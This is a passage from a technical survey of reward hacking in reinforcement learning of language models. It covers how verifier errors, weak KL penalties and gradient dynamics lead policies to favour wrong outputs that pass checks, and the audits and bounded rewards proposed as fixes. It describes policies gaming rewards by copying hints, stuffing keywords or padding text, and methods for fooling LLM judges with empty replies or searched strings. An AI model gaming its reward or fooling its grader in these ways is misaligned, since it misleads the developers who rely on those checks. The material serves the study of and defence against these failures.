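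Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if the errors in a score are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an overestimate falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the probability that the starting policy produces an output overrated by more than t is 1/t². A new policy could behave like the old one 99.9% of the time and otherwise pick an output overrated by more than a million. Such outputs are overrated by two million on average, so the policy's average score rises by about 2,000, but the outputs need not be any better than before. The new policy's KL divergence from the old one is at most 0.001 × ln(10¹²), or 0.028, so the penalty is very small. Choosing a higher t and a smaller share of extreme outputs can raise the score further with even less KL divergence.

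With lighter tails, such as those of a Gaussian distribution, reaching extreme outputs requires too much KL divergence for this to work. The paper shows that relaxing the penalty does raise true quality if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Its tests of existing reward models were consistent with light tails, so the theorem describes a failure that could happen but that these tests did not find.

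*Correlated Proxies*, the source of the first section's definition of hacking, argues for a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which squares probability ratios where KL takes their logarithm. For the policy above, the chi-squared divergence is about a million. The choice of algorithm can also limit the effect of one overestimate on each update. In a group of eight, GRPO gives a single output an advantage of at most 2.65, however extreme its score. The policy can still move towards that output over many updates.

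A pass/fail reward is bounded, so it can't have heavy tails. At the optimum of the penalised objective, the ratio of accepted errors to correct outputs on each prompt is also the same as before training. In practice, however, accepted errors can displace correct outputs during training.

### How accepted errors grow

The optimum is calculated as if each output's probability could be adjusted separately, but a neural network's outputs share parameters, so an update that makes one more likely also affects others. Many training runs also use no KL penalty. A policy that is always correct then scores the same under the objective as one that always passes the check with wrong outputs, and the outcome depends on the path training takes.

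Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this path for a fixed pass/fail verifier. They assume that every correct output passes (no false negatives). They also replace sampled updates with gradient flow, an idealisation in which the parameters move continuously along the exact gradient of the expected reward. If p is the probability that an output passes and q is the fraction of passing outputs that are wrong (the hacked share), then correctness is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.70 to 0.80 while q rises from 0.30 to 0.40, correctness falls from 49% to 48% even though the reward improves.

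The hacked share grows at a given moment exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Here s_G is the average direction in which the parameters must move to make correct outputs more likely, and s_H and s_N are the corresponding directions for accepted errors and rejected outputs. The paper calls the first term leakage. It is positive if the change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct outputs. For example, if rejected answers were usually disorganised and accepted errors were the tidiest answers, learning to be tidy would favour the errors most. Leakage can also be negative, which holds errors back.

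The second term is hack bias. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of passing outputs, so training reinforces them more as they become more common. This term is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same.

The smallest example in the paper shows why gradient training departs from the penalised optimum. The policy has one adjustable number for each of the three groups. The log of the ratio of accepted errors to correct outputs changes at the rate (1 − p)(p_H − p_G), where p_H is the probability of an accepted error and p_G is the probability of a correct output. The ratio shifts further toward whichever group is more common, because the policy samples that group more often and so reinforces it more. Rad and colleagues find the same winner-take-all behaviour among equally rewarded correct solutions under GRPO. In their analysis,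 updates of the exponential form preserve the ratio.

Moya and colleagues then simulated a small artificial task in which they knew every output's correctness and could compute gradients exactly. Two-thirds of outputs passed at the start. With a hacked share of 10%, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and later fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. They also varied the leakage while holding the hacked share at 30%, by changing only the features of the rejected outputs. Correctness began to fall early when leakage was positive and kept rising when leakage was strongly negative. The initial hacked share is therefore not enough to predict how training will affect correctness. However, leakage would be hard to measure in a real system, because that requires knowing which accepted outputs are wrong.

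### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete record of the prompts, outputs, rewards and parameters from training can't guarantee that a developer will detect errors the verifier accepted. Suppose there are two worlds with the same verifier, one where every accepted output is correct and one where some are wrong. If training starts from the same model with the same random choices, the verifier returns the same rewards in both worlds, so the updates and the next outputs are also the same. The two records are therefore identical, and any test based on them gives the same result in both worlds.

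Knowing that a verifier makes errors isn't enough to identify which accepted outputs are wrong. The verifier's behaviour is consistent with one assignment of right and wrong labels to those outputs, and also with a second that reverses every label. Any guess about a particular accepted output is right under one assignment and wrong under the other, so no method can guarantee an error rate below one half. Automatic correction based on the record alone also fails, because an update that suppresses errors under one assignment suppresses correct outputs under the other.

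These results rule out a guarantee that covers every possible assignment of labels. A monitor can still detect a wrong output if it uses knowledge of the task that the verifier didn't supply.

The KL penalty does not supply such knowledge either, since it depends only on the current and starting policies. It limits how far the probability of accepted errors can move, but not in which direction. For a reward of 0 or 1 and a policy that starts at the reference, the paper derives

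KL ≤ (1 − p₀)/β and |change in p_H| ≤ √(KL/2)

where p₀ is the starting pass rate. Suppose p₀ is 50% and a developer wants these bounds to guarantee that accepted errors rise by no more than 10 percentage points. KL must then stay below 0.02, which requires a β of 25. At that strength, the best penalised policy passes 51% of the time, so the guarantee leaves almost no room for learning. Weaker penalties may still help in practice, but these bounds don't show that they will.

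### Correcting training with audits

Audits that determine whether accepted outputs are really correct can supply the missing information. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate the direction of parameter change that would make accepted errors more likely, and subtract it from the update. This correction could also make correct outputs less likely, because they share parameters with the errors. The researchers therefore first remove the part of the correction that lies along the reward gradient, so that it has no immediate effect on the overall pass rate. If the correction then lowers the probability of accepted errors, the probability of correct outputs must rise by the same amount.

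This last step assumes no false negatives. If the verifier rejects some correct outputs, the pass rate no longer accounts for all of them, and total correctness can fall even as accepted errors decline. The formal guarantee also requires that the audits cover every error the policy produces and that the correction stay strong enough throughout training. Auditing a random sample of accepted outputs still gives the right direction on average if each discovered error is weighted by the inverse of its probability of being audited, but the estimate is noisy when audits are rare.

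The language-model test used Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table of rules. The verifier looked only at the last two of the twelve resulting digits. Every prompt contained a hint that ended correctly but had at least one wrong digit earlier, so copying it passed the check. The authors taught the model both to solve the task and to copy the hint, and then ran 20 rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty. These are the average results on test prompts over five runs, for a model whose final preparatory examples were 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that fail the check:

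| Training | Accepted outputs audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | none | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | all | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with projected correction | one quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | all | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | one quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

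Ordinary GRPO raised the pass rate to 99.4% while almost eliminating correct answers. Auditing a quarter of accepted outputs preserved most of the benefit of full auditing and took about 72 labels per run instead of 293. "Projected" refers to the step that protects the pass rate. After five rounds, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with this step and 65.6% without it, but by the end the simpler correction did about as well.

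The test shows that the mechanism can work in a language model, but the conditions favoured both the problem and the remedy. Accepted errors were already more common than correct answers at the start, and the hint made them easy to produce. The audits were always accurate. The experiment also lacks an obvious comparison with ordinary GRPO in which audited errors receive a reward of zero. With full auditing, that would amount to training on a perfect verifier.

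### Random errors in both directions

Rad and colleagues allow false negatives as well as false positives, but they assume that errors strike at random. A correct output passes with one fixed probability and a wrong output with another. The difference is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that does no better than a coin has J = 0. J is also the gap between the average reward of a correct output and that of a wrong one, so its sign decides the direction of learning. Under GRPO, the probability w of a wrong output changes at a rate proportional to

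−(J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy reward. If J is positive, w falls towards zero. If J is negative, it rises towards one. The authors conclude that noise with a positive J changes the rate of learning but not its fate.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and deliberately flipped the results of unit tests. Accuracy on new problems was about 12.8% before training. After 1,410 updates, the averages over five runs were as follows:

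| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The change of direction near J = 0 matches the theory well. The noisy runs were still behind the clean ones when the experiment stopped, so it can't confirm that noisy and clean training end in the same place, and the paper takes no position on whether they do.

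With J at 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The σ in the equation explains this better than the paper does. The paper connects it with its result that wrong outputs disappear faster late in training when there are no false negatives, but that would favour the run with only false positives, which did worse. When a model is usually wrong, false negatives leave few rewards and a small σ, so dividing by σ magnifies each genuine success. At 12.8% accuracy, the equation predicts learning about 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives as with the false positives. This assumes very large groups, and for groups of eight, as in the experiment, the ratio falls to about 1.25. Above 50% accuracy, the equation predicts that false negatives do more harm.

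With a KL penalty, noise also affects the final result. When errors are random, training to the penalised optimum multiplies the odds of a correct output by exp(J/β). With β = 0.5 and a reward of 0 or 1, a policy that starts at 20% correct reaches 65% under a perfect verifier but only 31% at J = 0.3. With a much smaller β, both would end near 100%.

A developer who knows the error rates can try to undo the noise by subtracting the false-positive rate from the reward and dividing by J, which gives a score whose average equals the true reward. Cai and colleagues develop a correction of this type and a second one that they found more stable under heavy noise. The second needs only the false-negative rate, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies. Either correction must be applied after GRPO's comparison within the group, which would otherwise cancel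 it.

### When the policy can find the errors

Random errors give the policy nothing to exploit, since no wrong output passes more reliably than another. In the digit task of Moya and colleagues, however, copying the hint always passed. Before GRPO, 56% of the model's wrong outputs passed and no correct output failed, so J was 0.44. Under the theory of random errors, correctness should have risen, but training instead shifted the model toward the wrong outputs that passed. By the end, over 99% of wrong outputs passed, and J had fallen to nearly zero.

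Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. They cite a study by Egashira and colleagues in which damage depended on how often the policy already produced the feature that fooled the checker, multiplied by the advantage the feature brought. The policy did not exploit a feature that fooled the checker only half the time. Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory for exploitable errors under group-relative training the field's largest gap. The growth condition of Moya and colleagues fills part of this gap, but it applies to exact gradient flow on the raw reward, not to GRPO's normalised advantages.

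*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) analyses GRPO, without the division by the standard deviation, for one kind of exploitable error. A model must say whether a program is correct or buggy. A test can confirm a bug if the model supplies an input that triggers it, but no finite set of tests can prove a program correct. The model therefore receives a reward of b for answering "correct" without confirmation, and r for answering "buggy" with an input that triggers the bug. On a buggy program, the wrong answer, "correct", always earns b, while "buggy" earns r only with probability p, the model's success rate at finding such inputs. As a first approximation, training favours the right answer when pr/b is above 1.

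The success rate p can improve during training, however. Below the threshold, the model attempts the right verdict less and less often, but the attempts it still makes get better. If p rises fast enough, it crosses the threshold before the attempts disappear, and they become more frequent again. An experiment on logic puzzles with the same reward structure compared a real checker with a lottery that rewarded the right verdict at random. The lottery's probability equalled the model's initial success rate, so both rewards had the same expected value at the start. At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker fell and then recovered, giving the right verdict on 68% to 85% of the puzzles where the unchecked verdict was false. All four lottery runs collapsed.

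A larger reward for confirmed bugs is not always better, because updates on buggy programs also make the model more likely to call correct ones buggy. At a ratio of 3, the two code models in the study accepted only 45% and 52% of correct programs. The analysis suggests starting with a high ratio and lowering it once the success rate has risen. On a harder version of the puzzles, three runs trained this way gave the right verdict at least 67% of the time at a ratio of 0.92, while runs that used that ratio from the start ended at 47% or less.

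## How accurate the graders are before training starts

The theory takes a grader's error rates as given. To measure them, researchers collect outputs, label each one correct or incorrect, and compare the labels with the grader's verdicts. Because the set of outputs is fixed, the test measures how accurately the grader judges ordinary mistakes, but not how accurate it is once training favours outputs that it wrongly accepts.

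### Precision and recall on hard mathematics

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested graders on 750 responses to 250 mathematics problems. Half the problems have answers in formats that tend to confuse checkers. Experts found the other half difficult, and a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, solves them less than 5% of the time. Most graders give a verdict directly. AceMath-7B-RM gives a score, so the researchers chose thresholds and, for each one, accepted the responses whose scores reached it.

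| Grader | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple rule-based checker | 10.1% | 97.5% | 0.3% | 53.6% |
| Math-Verify rules, original library | 38.6% | 96.1% | 1.6% | 67.6% |
| Math-Verify rules, as packaged in the verl training software | 68.4% | 100% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| general-verifier, a language model trained to compare answers | 49.5% | 89.3% | 6.3% | 70.9% |
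| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 67.7% | 46.4% | 73.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 72.7% | 33.5% | 75.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 76.6% | 23.9% | 74.9% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 78.5% | 18.1% | 71.9% |

These percentages are consistent with a set of 386 correct responses and 364 wrong ones. Recall is the share of correct responses that a grader accepts, and precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct. The simple checker accepts 39 correct responses and 1 wrong one, so its recall is 10.1% (39/386) and its precision is 97.5% (39/40). At its lowest threshold, AceMath-7B-RM accepts 354 correct responses and 169 wrong ones, so its recall is 91.7% (354/386) but its precision is only 67.7% (354/523).

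A grader's precision also depends on how often the policy answers correctly. If only 10% of responses were correct, as might happen early in training on hard problems, AceMath-7B-RM would have a precision of 18% at the same recall and false-positive rate.

J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, determines the direction of learning when errors are random. It is 0.68 for the better version of Math-Verify, 0.10 for the simple checker, and between 0.44 and 0.51 for AceMath-7B-RM, depending on the threshold. The best rule-based checker therefore beats the learned scorer at every threshold, even on problems that the researchers picked partly because rules handle them badly.

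But the table probably understates how useful the scorer is in training. GRPO uses only the differences between scores for the same problem. The table applies one threshold to all 250 problems, which lowers the measured accuracy of a scorer that ranks the responses to each problem well but gives higher scores on some problems than on others. A yes-or-no test also ignores differences among wrong responses, which Tao and colleagues want the scorer to capture when they combine it with a checker.

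Error rates also change with the test set. Gupta and Joshi report another study in which AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In the table above, the false-positive rate at a similar recall is 18.1%. The wrong answers in the other study were artificially corrupted responses, which may be easier to recognise than the mistakes language models make on their own.

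### Correct answers in an unexpected form

Rule-based checkers also have low recall on problems commonly used for training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 8,000 responses to problems from four such data sets. GPT-4o labelled the responses as correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. On responses from a strong open model, three rule-based checkers each had a precision above 99%, but their average recall was 86%. It fell to 78% on the hardest of the mathematics sets and below 60% on general science. For example, a checker that expects "3 hours" may reject "180 minutes".

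Recall was lower for responses from stronger models. The researchers attribute this to strong models solving harder problems, whose answers are more complicated to write and therefore harder to match. If so, a checker becomes less accurate as the policy improves, and its accuracy falls most on problems where successes are still rare.

Some of these failures have trivial causes. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers in ways that can't change their mathematical meaning and tested four widely used checkers on them. Any rejection is provably a mistake, so no labeling is needed. Across 307,420 verdicts, the share of rewrites that a checker accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of cases, which makes the gap between the two Math-Verify versions in the table less surprising. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation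 caused 93% of the failures on answer forms it was supposed to handle. A developer could fix much of this by cleaning up the text before training.

Rules can also accept wrong answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the same audit found a checker that accepts any answer off by one when the correct answer is 10,000 or more. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 would have this effect.

A language model can recognise many equivalent answers that rule-based graders miss. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) gathered 168 cases where the rule-based Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed on answers such as matrices, intervals and piecewise functions. Human labels supported o3 in 94% of them. This is good evidence for preferring o3 on such answers, but it doesn't measure o3's overall accuracy, because the sample excludes every case where both graders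 made the same mistake.

### Replies with no answer in them

Model judges can also fail by accepting replies that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed and the policy began to produce only short phrases of the kind that introduce a solution. The judge kept accepting these phrases even though it could see the reference answer. The researchers then tested a range of judges on five sets of questions, using ten such replies, such as a blank space, a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase.

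The table compares the results with two ordinary tests. The first is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with people on 500 responses, from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. The second is VerifyBench, a public set of responses with human labels.

| Judge | Agreement with people (kappa) | VerifyBench accuracy | Empty replies accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 94.15% | 14.6% |
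| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 94.30% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 89.05% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 92.50% | 80.6% |
| general-verifier | 0.70 | 67.65% | 9.7% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 94.45% | 0.1% |

Qwen2.5-72B and Master-RM-7B grade ordinary responses almost equally well, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts two-thirds of the empty replies and Master-RM-7B accepts almost none. Ordinary test sets contain few empty replies because models rarely write them when solving a problem.

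Zhao and colleagues built Master-RM-7B themselves. They took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The fragments didn't include any of the ten test replies, so the resistance carried over to text the judge hadn't seen in training.

A near-zero false-positive rate on the attacks tried so far may not carry over to new ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a later attack by Li, Wu and Liu, who searched for short strings to which the judge itself assigns high probability. These strings raised false-positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and data set. Those rates are an upper bound. More realistic additions to a response produced rates of 27.5% to 58% on judges based on Llama and at most 23% on those based on Qwen and Gemma. After Li and colleagues retrained judges to resist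 the strings they had found, a new search still found strings with false-positive rates between 8.75% and 31%.

The judge's prompt also affects its accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt and left only the response and the reference answer, the share of empty replies that Qwen2.5-72B accepted fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-domain questions. Asking for reasoning before the verdict and taking a majority of five votes helped the 72-billion-parameter judge slightly but made the 7-billion-parameter one much worse.

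Prompts may also explain a conflict between studies. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of misleading reply on 471 problems, and meaningless symbols fooled Qwen2.5-72B only 0.4% of the time. They conclude that judges that write out their reasoning are easier to fool than discriminative ones, which return a verdict directly, but a judge's size and training data may matter as much as the form of its output. The discriminative verifier xVerify-3B-Ia failed at most 1.1% of the time on any of the six main patterns, and Qwen2.5-72B, which writes out its reasoning, failed at most 1.3% of the time.

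The measured accuracy of general-verifier depends heavily on the test. Huang and colleagues tried it on responses that a rule-based checker had rejected and found it among the most accurate model-based graders, with 90% precision and 86% recall. Tao and colleagues measured its recall at 49.5%. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, it accepted a blank reply as correct on 66.8% of MATH problems, but a single comma on 1.6%.

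Using several judges gives less protection than using the same number of independent ones, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent ones. Models that grade individual reasoning steps also have weaknesses. *EST-PRM* (2026) altered solutions in three ways, including padding them with extra steps, and found that the most damaging alteration varied by grader. A filter for unusual scores caught almost none of the altered solutions, because their scores stayed within the range for unaltered solutions.

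### Unit tests that accept broken code

A test suite runs a program on a limited number of inputs, so it can pass a program that fails on others. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers gave HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by up to 19% to 29%, depending on the number of attempts. For MBPP, a similar set, the original tests passed 15.3% of the samples that extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those samples were wrong, so the extended tests had faults too.

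Larger software tasks have the same problem. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix a real bug, and its patch counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) used an attacker to write patches that pass the tests but are known to be wrong. The attacker succeeded on 18.4% of sampled tasks at the first attempt and on 28.5% after several. On R2E-Gym, a set whose tests serve as a training reward, it succeeded on at least 25%. These figures count tasks where a wrong patch can pass, so the share of ordinary wrong patches that pass could be much lower.

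Adding tests can repair vulnerable tasks, but a new test can be too strict. In this audit, 61.9% of the extra tests that language models wrote rejected the project's own correct patch. Running each new test against that patch catches this fault. With that check in place, an automatic procedure repaired 9 of 11 vulnerable tasks for $3.60.

A proof checker such as Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. An audit cited by Gupta and Joshi lists 4,833 possible faults across five benchmarks of formal mathematics, 398 of them mechanically proven. The faults include statements that have no real content and statements that are impossible to prove.

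A developer might ask a language model to inspect code that passes its tests. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) built 517 transcripts of coding sessions, 249 honest and the rest containing some exploit. They scored detectors with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the two classes. The best model they tested, GPT-5.2, scored 63% when it could compare several transcripts and 45% when it saw one at a time. Random guessing on the whole set would score about 50%. Models did worst on exploits that require understanding what the code was for, but human reviewers did not.

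### Object counts and human taste

When a program uses a detector to count the objects in an image, it is more likely to miscount as the number of objects grows. Suppose the detector finds each zebra with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and never reports one that isn't there. The program then accepts 86% of correct images of three zebras, but only 66% of correct images of eight. It therefore rejects correct images most often on prompts that ask for many objects, which are also the hardest for generators.

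Positions are harder to check with fixed rules than counts are. *SpatialReward* uses detectors to locate the objects, then has a vision-language model reason about relations that fixed rules handle badly. It reports that training with this reward gave results closer to human judgments. That is encouraging, but the finding is about the trained generator's pictures and doesn't show how often the check and a person would agree on the same picture.

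The usual test of a preference scorer is to show it two pictures made from the same prompt and check whether it picks the one a person chose. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues ran this test with pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human choices. They also had a language model add detail to the prompts, generated a new picture from each, and tested whether scorers preferred the new picture to the one people had chosen.

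| Scorer | Agrees with the human choice | Prefers the picture from the refined prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aesthetics predictor | 50.9% | 77.8% |
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| HPS v2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| ICT-HP, the researchers' own scorer | 66.4% | 100% |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. PickScore, the best at predicting human choices, still got about a quarter of the pairs wrong, and it may have had an advantage because the same group released both it and the Pick-a-Pic data. People also disagree about such pictures, so no scorer could reach 100%. The aesthetics predictor, the kind of model Black and colleagues use as a reward, did no better than guessing on these pairs. It ignores the prompt, and two images of similar quality may differ mainly in how well they match it.

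The researchers argue that many scorers mark down improved pictures, and they trace this to CLIP, a network that measures how closely an image matches a caption. They approximate its score as

score ≈ I(v;t) / √(I(t) · I(v))

where I(t) is the amount of information in the text, I(v) the amount in the image, and I(v;t) the amount they share. Suppose the text and the image each contain 10 units and share 8, which gives a score of 0.8. A richer picture might contain 20 units and share 9 of them with the text. It matches the prompt better, but its score falls to 9/√200, or 0.64. Detail that the prompt doesn't mention counts against the picture.

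The table only partly supports this argument. CLIP barely separated the refined pictures from the others and ImageReward favoured them only slightly, but PickScore and HPS v2 scored them higher in more than 70% of cases. Ba and colleagues also built their ranking on the assumption that the refined pictures were better. Their own scorer may have reached 100% by learning to recognise pictures from refined prompts or newer generators. It did worse than PickScore on the pairs that people had judged.

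### When the outputs respond to the grader

A grader's accuracy on a fixed test set may not hold during training, because the policy generates the outputs being graded and produces more of whatever the grader accepts. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small verifier on labelled examples, which raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But it also became easier to fool with misleading prefixes, whose success rate rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. A policy trained against the fine-tuned verifier learned to exploit it. A policy trained against the original verifier did not, although the researchers' probes could fool that verifier too. They suspect that this second policy was too weak to find the flaws. If so, probes can reveal flaws that only a more capable policy would exploit.

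A verifier's error rate on individual samples isn't enough to predict its effect on training, as Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. The rate also depends on which model writes the outputs, even when no model has been trained against the verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier, which works without a reference answer, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a strong model's.

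*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined solutions that passed the tests on five coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks. The share of passes obtained by exploiting the task generally rose from one model release to the next, then dropped with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, most sharply on SWE-bench Pro. Access to the network and to a project's history varied between runs, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the model. They do show that the same test suite can have a low false-positive rate with one model and a high rate with another.

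Developers find many faults only after training begins. In the run described in *Avalon-M1* (2026), developers audited the training tasks in advance but still merged 305 fixes across 114 task repositories during training. One public task set returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback. Another left the official fix in the project's version history, where the policy could read it.

A test before training can predict much more when it covers every possible case. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studies decisions that follow a rulebook written as code. Running the code gives both the right decision and the reason for it, so the researchers could measure a flawed grader's mistakes exactly. A rulebook with one rule missing gave the wrong decision in 10.1% of the 124,416 possible situations. The researchers also measured how often a grader ranked an unfaithful explanation above a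 faithful one. A grader that looked only at the decision did so 50.4% of the time. This rate and the direction of the grader's errors together predicted which of four outcomes a training run would have. But the method requires an exact grader to compare against, and a developer who has one could train on it directly.

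## Training experiments with language models

Researchers train copies of one model with different rewards, then compare the copies on a gold-standard measure to see what each learned from its reward.

*Tulu 3* included an early comparison of this kind. Its recipe ended with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks such as mathematics problems, and the researchers tried adding a reward model's scores to the checker's reward. The checker's reward worked better alone, and they suspected that the scores added noise. But a program can check most of what the user wants on a mathematics problem, and the result differs when the check covers only part of the request.

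### Constraint checks and the quality of answers

Short programs can check many of the conditions that people often attach to requests, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, used GRPO to train a model on requests with several conditions attached. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model as it was before its final training stage. The reward was the sum of the scores for each condition the answer met, so an answer that met only some of them received partial credit.

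They tested the model on IFEval, whose 25 types of condition also appeared in training, and on IFBench, a new benchmark with 58 types that did not. They measured the quality of ordinary answers with AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares each reply with one from another model.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before verifiable rewards | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
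| Tulu 3's own final stage | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 |
| Constraint checks | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |
| Constraint checks and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 | – |

Training a model with programs that checked whether its answers met stated conditions made it better at meeting even unfamiliar conditions, but its AlpacaEval score fell by more than a third. GPT-4.1 also preferred the original model's answers when given the requests without their conditions. In one extreme case, a word problem about a flower shop came with a list of keywords and a minimum length, and the trained model filled its answer with the keywords in bold. The programs checked only the conditions, not the quality of the answer. Sparsity can't explain this failure, because the reward gave partial credit.

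Pyatkin and colleagues then added a general reward model. An answer that met at least some conditions gained 1 point if the reward model scored it above 7, close to that model's average, and lost half a point otherwise. This recovered 84% of the lost AlpacaEval score but kept only 24% of the gain on IFBench. The run lasted 1,100 steps, while the paper's runs typically took about 2,000, so the shorter training may also have contributed to the difference.

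*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in five settings, with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.6 Sol rated each answer from 1 to 10 on how well it served the underlying request. On average, training on the checks alone raised the IFBench score from 27.0 to 44.9 and lowered the quality rating from 4.51 to 2.96.

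Some loss of quality may be unavoidable, since it is hard to write a good tiramisu recipe without using any word twice. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the original model had already met the conditions, so a model could meet them and still answer better.

Yoon and colleagues noticed that the trained models' answers had become very unlikely as replies to the bare request, according to the original model. They therefore added a bonus for answers that the original model considered likely. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B without its reasoning mode:

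| Reward | IFBench | Quality | Average length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checks alone | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checks and likelihood bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| Checks and bounded likelihood bonus | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |

The simple likelihood bonus led to a new form of reward hacking. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so the policy wrote long, repetitive answers that scored well on likelihood but were worse than before. The bounded version, called CALIF, sets limits on likelihood using two answers from the original model. The lower limit comes from an answer to the request with its conditions, and the upper limit comes from an answer to the request without them. An answer earns the bonus only if its likelihood falls between the limits, and it earns no reward at all above the upper limit.

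CALIF kept quality at its original level, but its IFBench gain across the five settings was only 43% of the gain from training with the checks alone. On three benchmarks where a judge applies criteria covering both the conditions and the substance of the answer, CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training with the checks alone did so in 14.

A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute. For Qwen3-1.7B, raising the penalty coefficient β from 0.001 to 0.05 restored the quality rating to 3.98 but left the IFBench score at 23.0, barely above its starting point.

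A more obvious fix than CALIF is to add a bonus from a language-model judge. For the Tulu model, training with a bonus from a 30-billion-parameter judge led to a quality rating of 5.43 and an IFBench score of 26.9, while CALIF led to 5.23 and 29.8. The judge had an advantage on quality because it used the same instructions as the final evaluation. CALIF doesn't need a second model, but it relies on the original model already answering the bare request well.

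### Unit tests and a learned score for software agents

For software repair, a test suite checks more of what the user wants, but it returns only a pass or a fail after a long series of actions. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to read the full record of an attempt and estimate the probability that it had solved the task. They then trained a coding agent, based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using test results, the reward model's score or both as the reward. They used GSPO, an algorithm related to GRPO that applies clipping to whole outputs instead of single tokens.

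In the hybrid reward, a passing attempt earns 1 + s, a failing one earns s, and an unfinished one earns s − 0.5, where s is the learned score between 0 and 1. A passing attempt therefore never earns less than a failing one, and the learned score separates attempts with the same test result. If every attempt in a group fails, a reward based only on tests produces no update, but the hybrid reward still does. Tao and colleagues built a related hybrid reward for mathematics.

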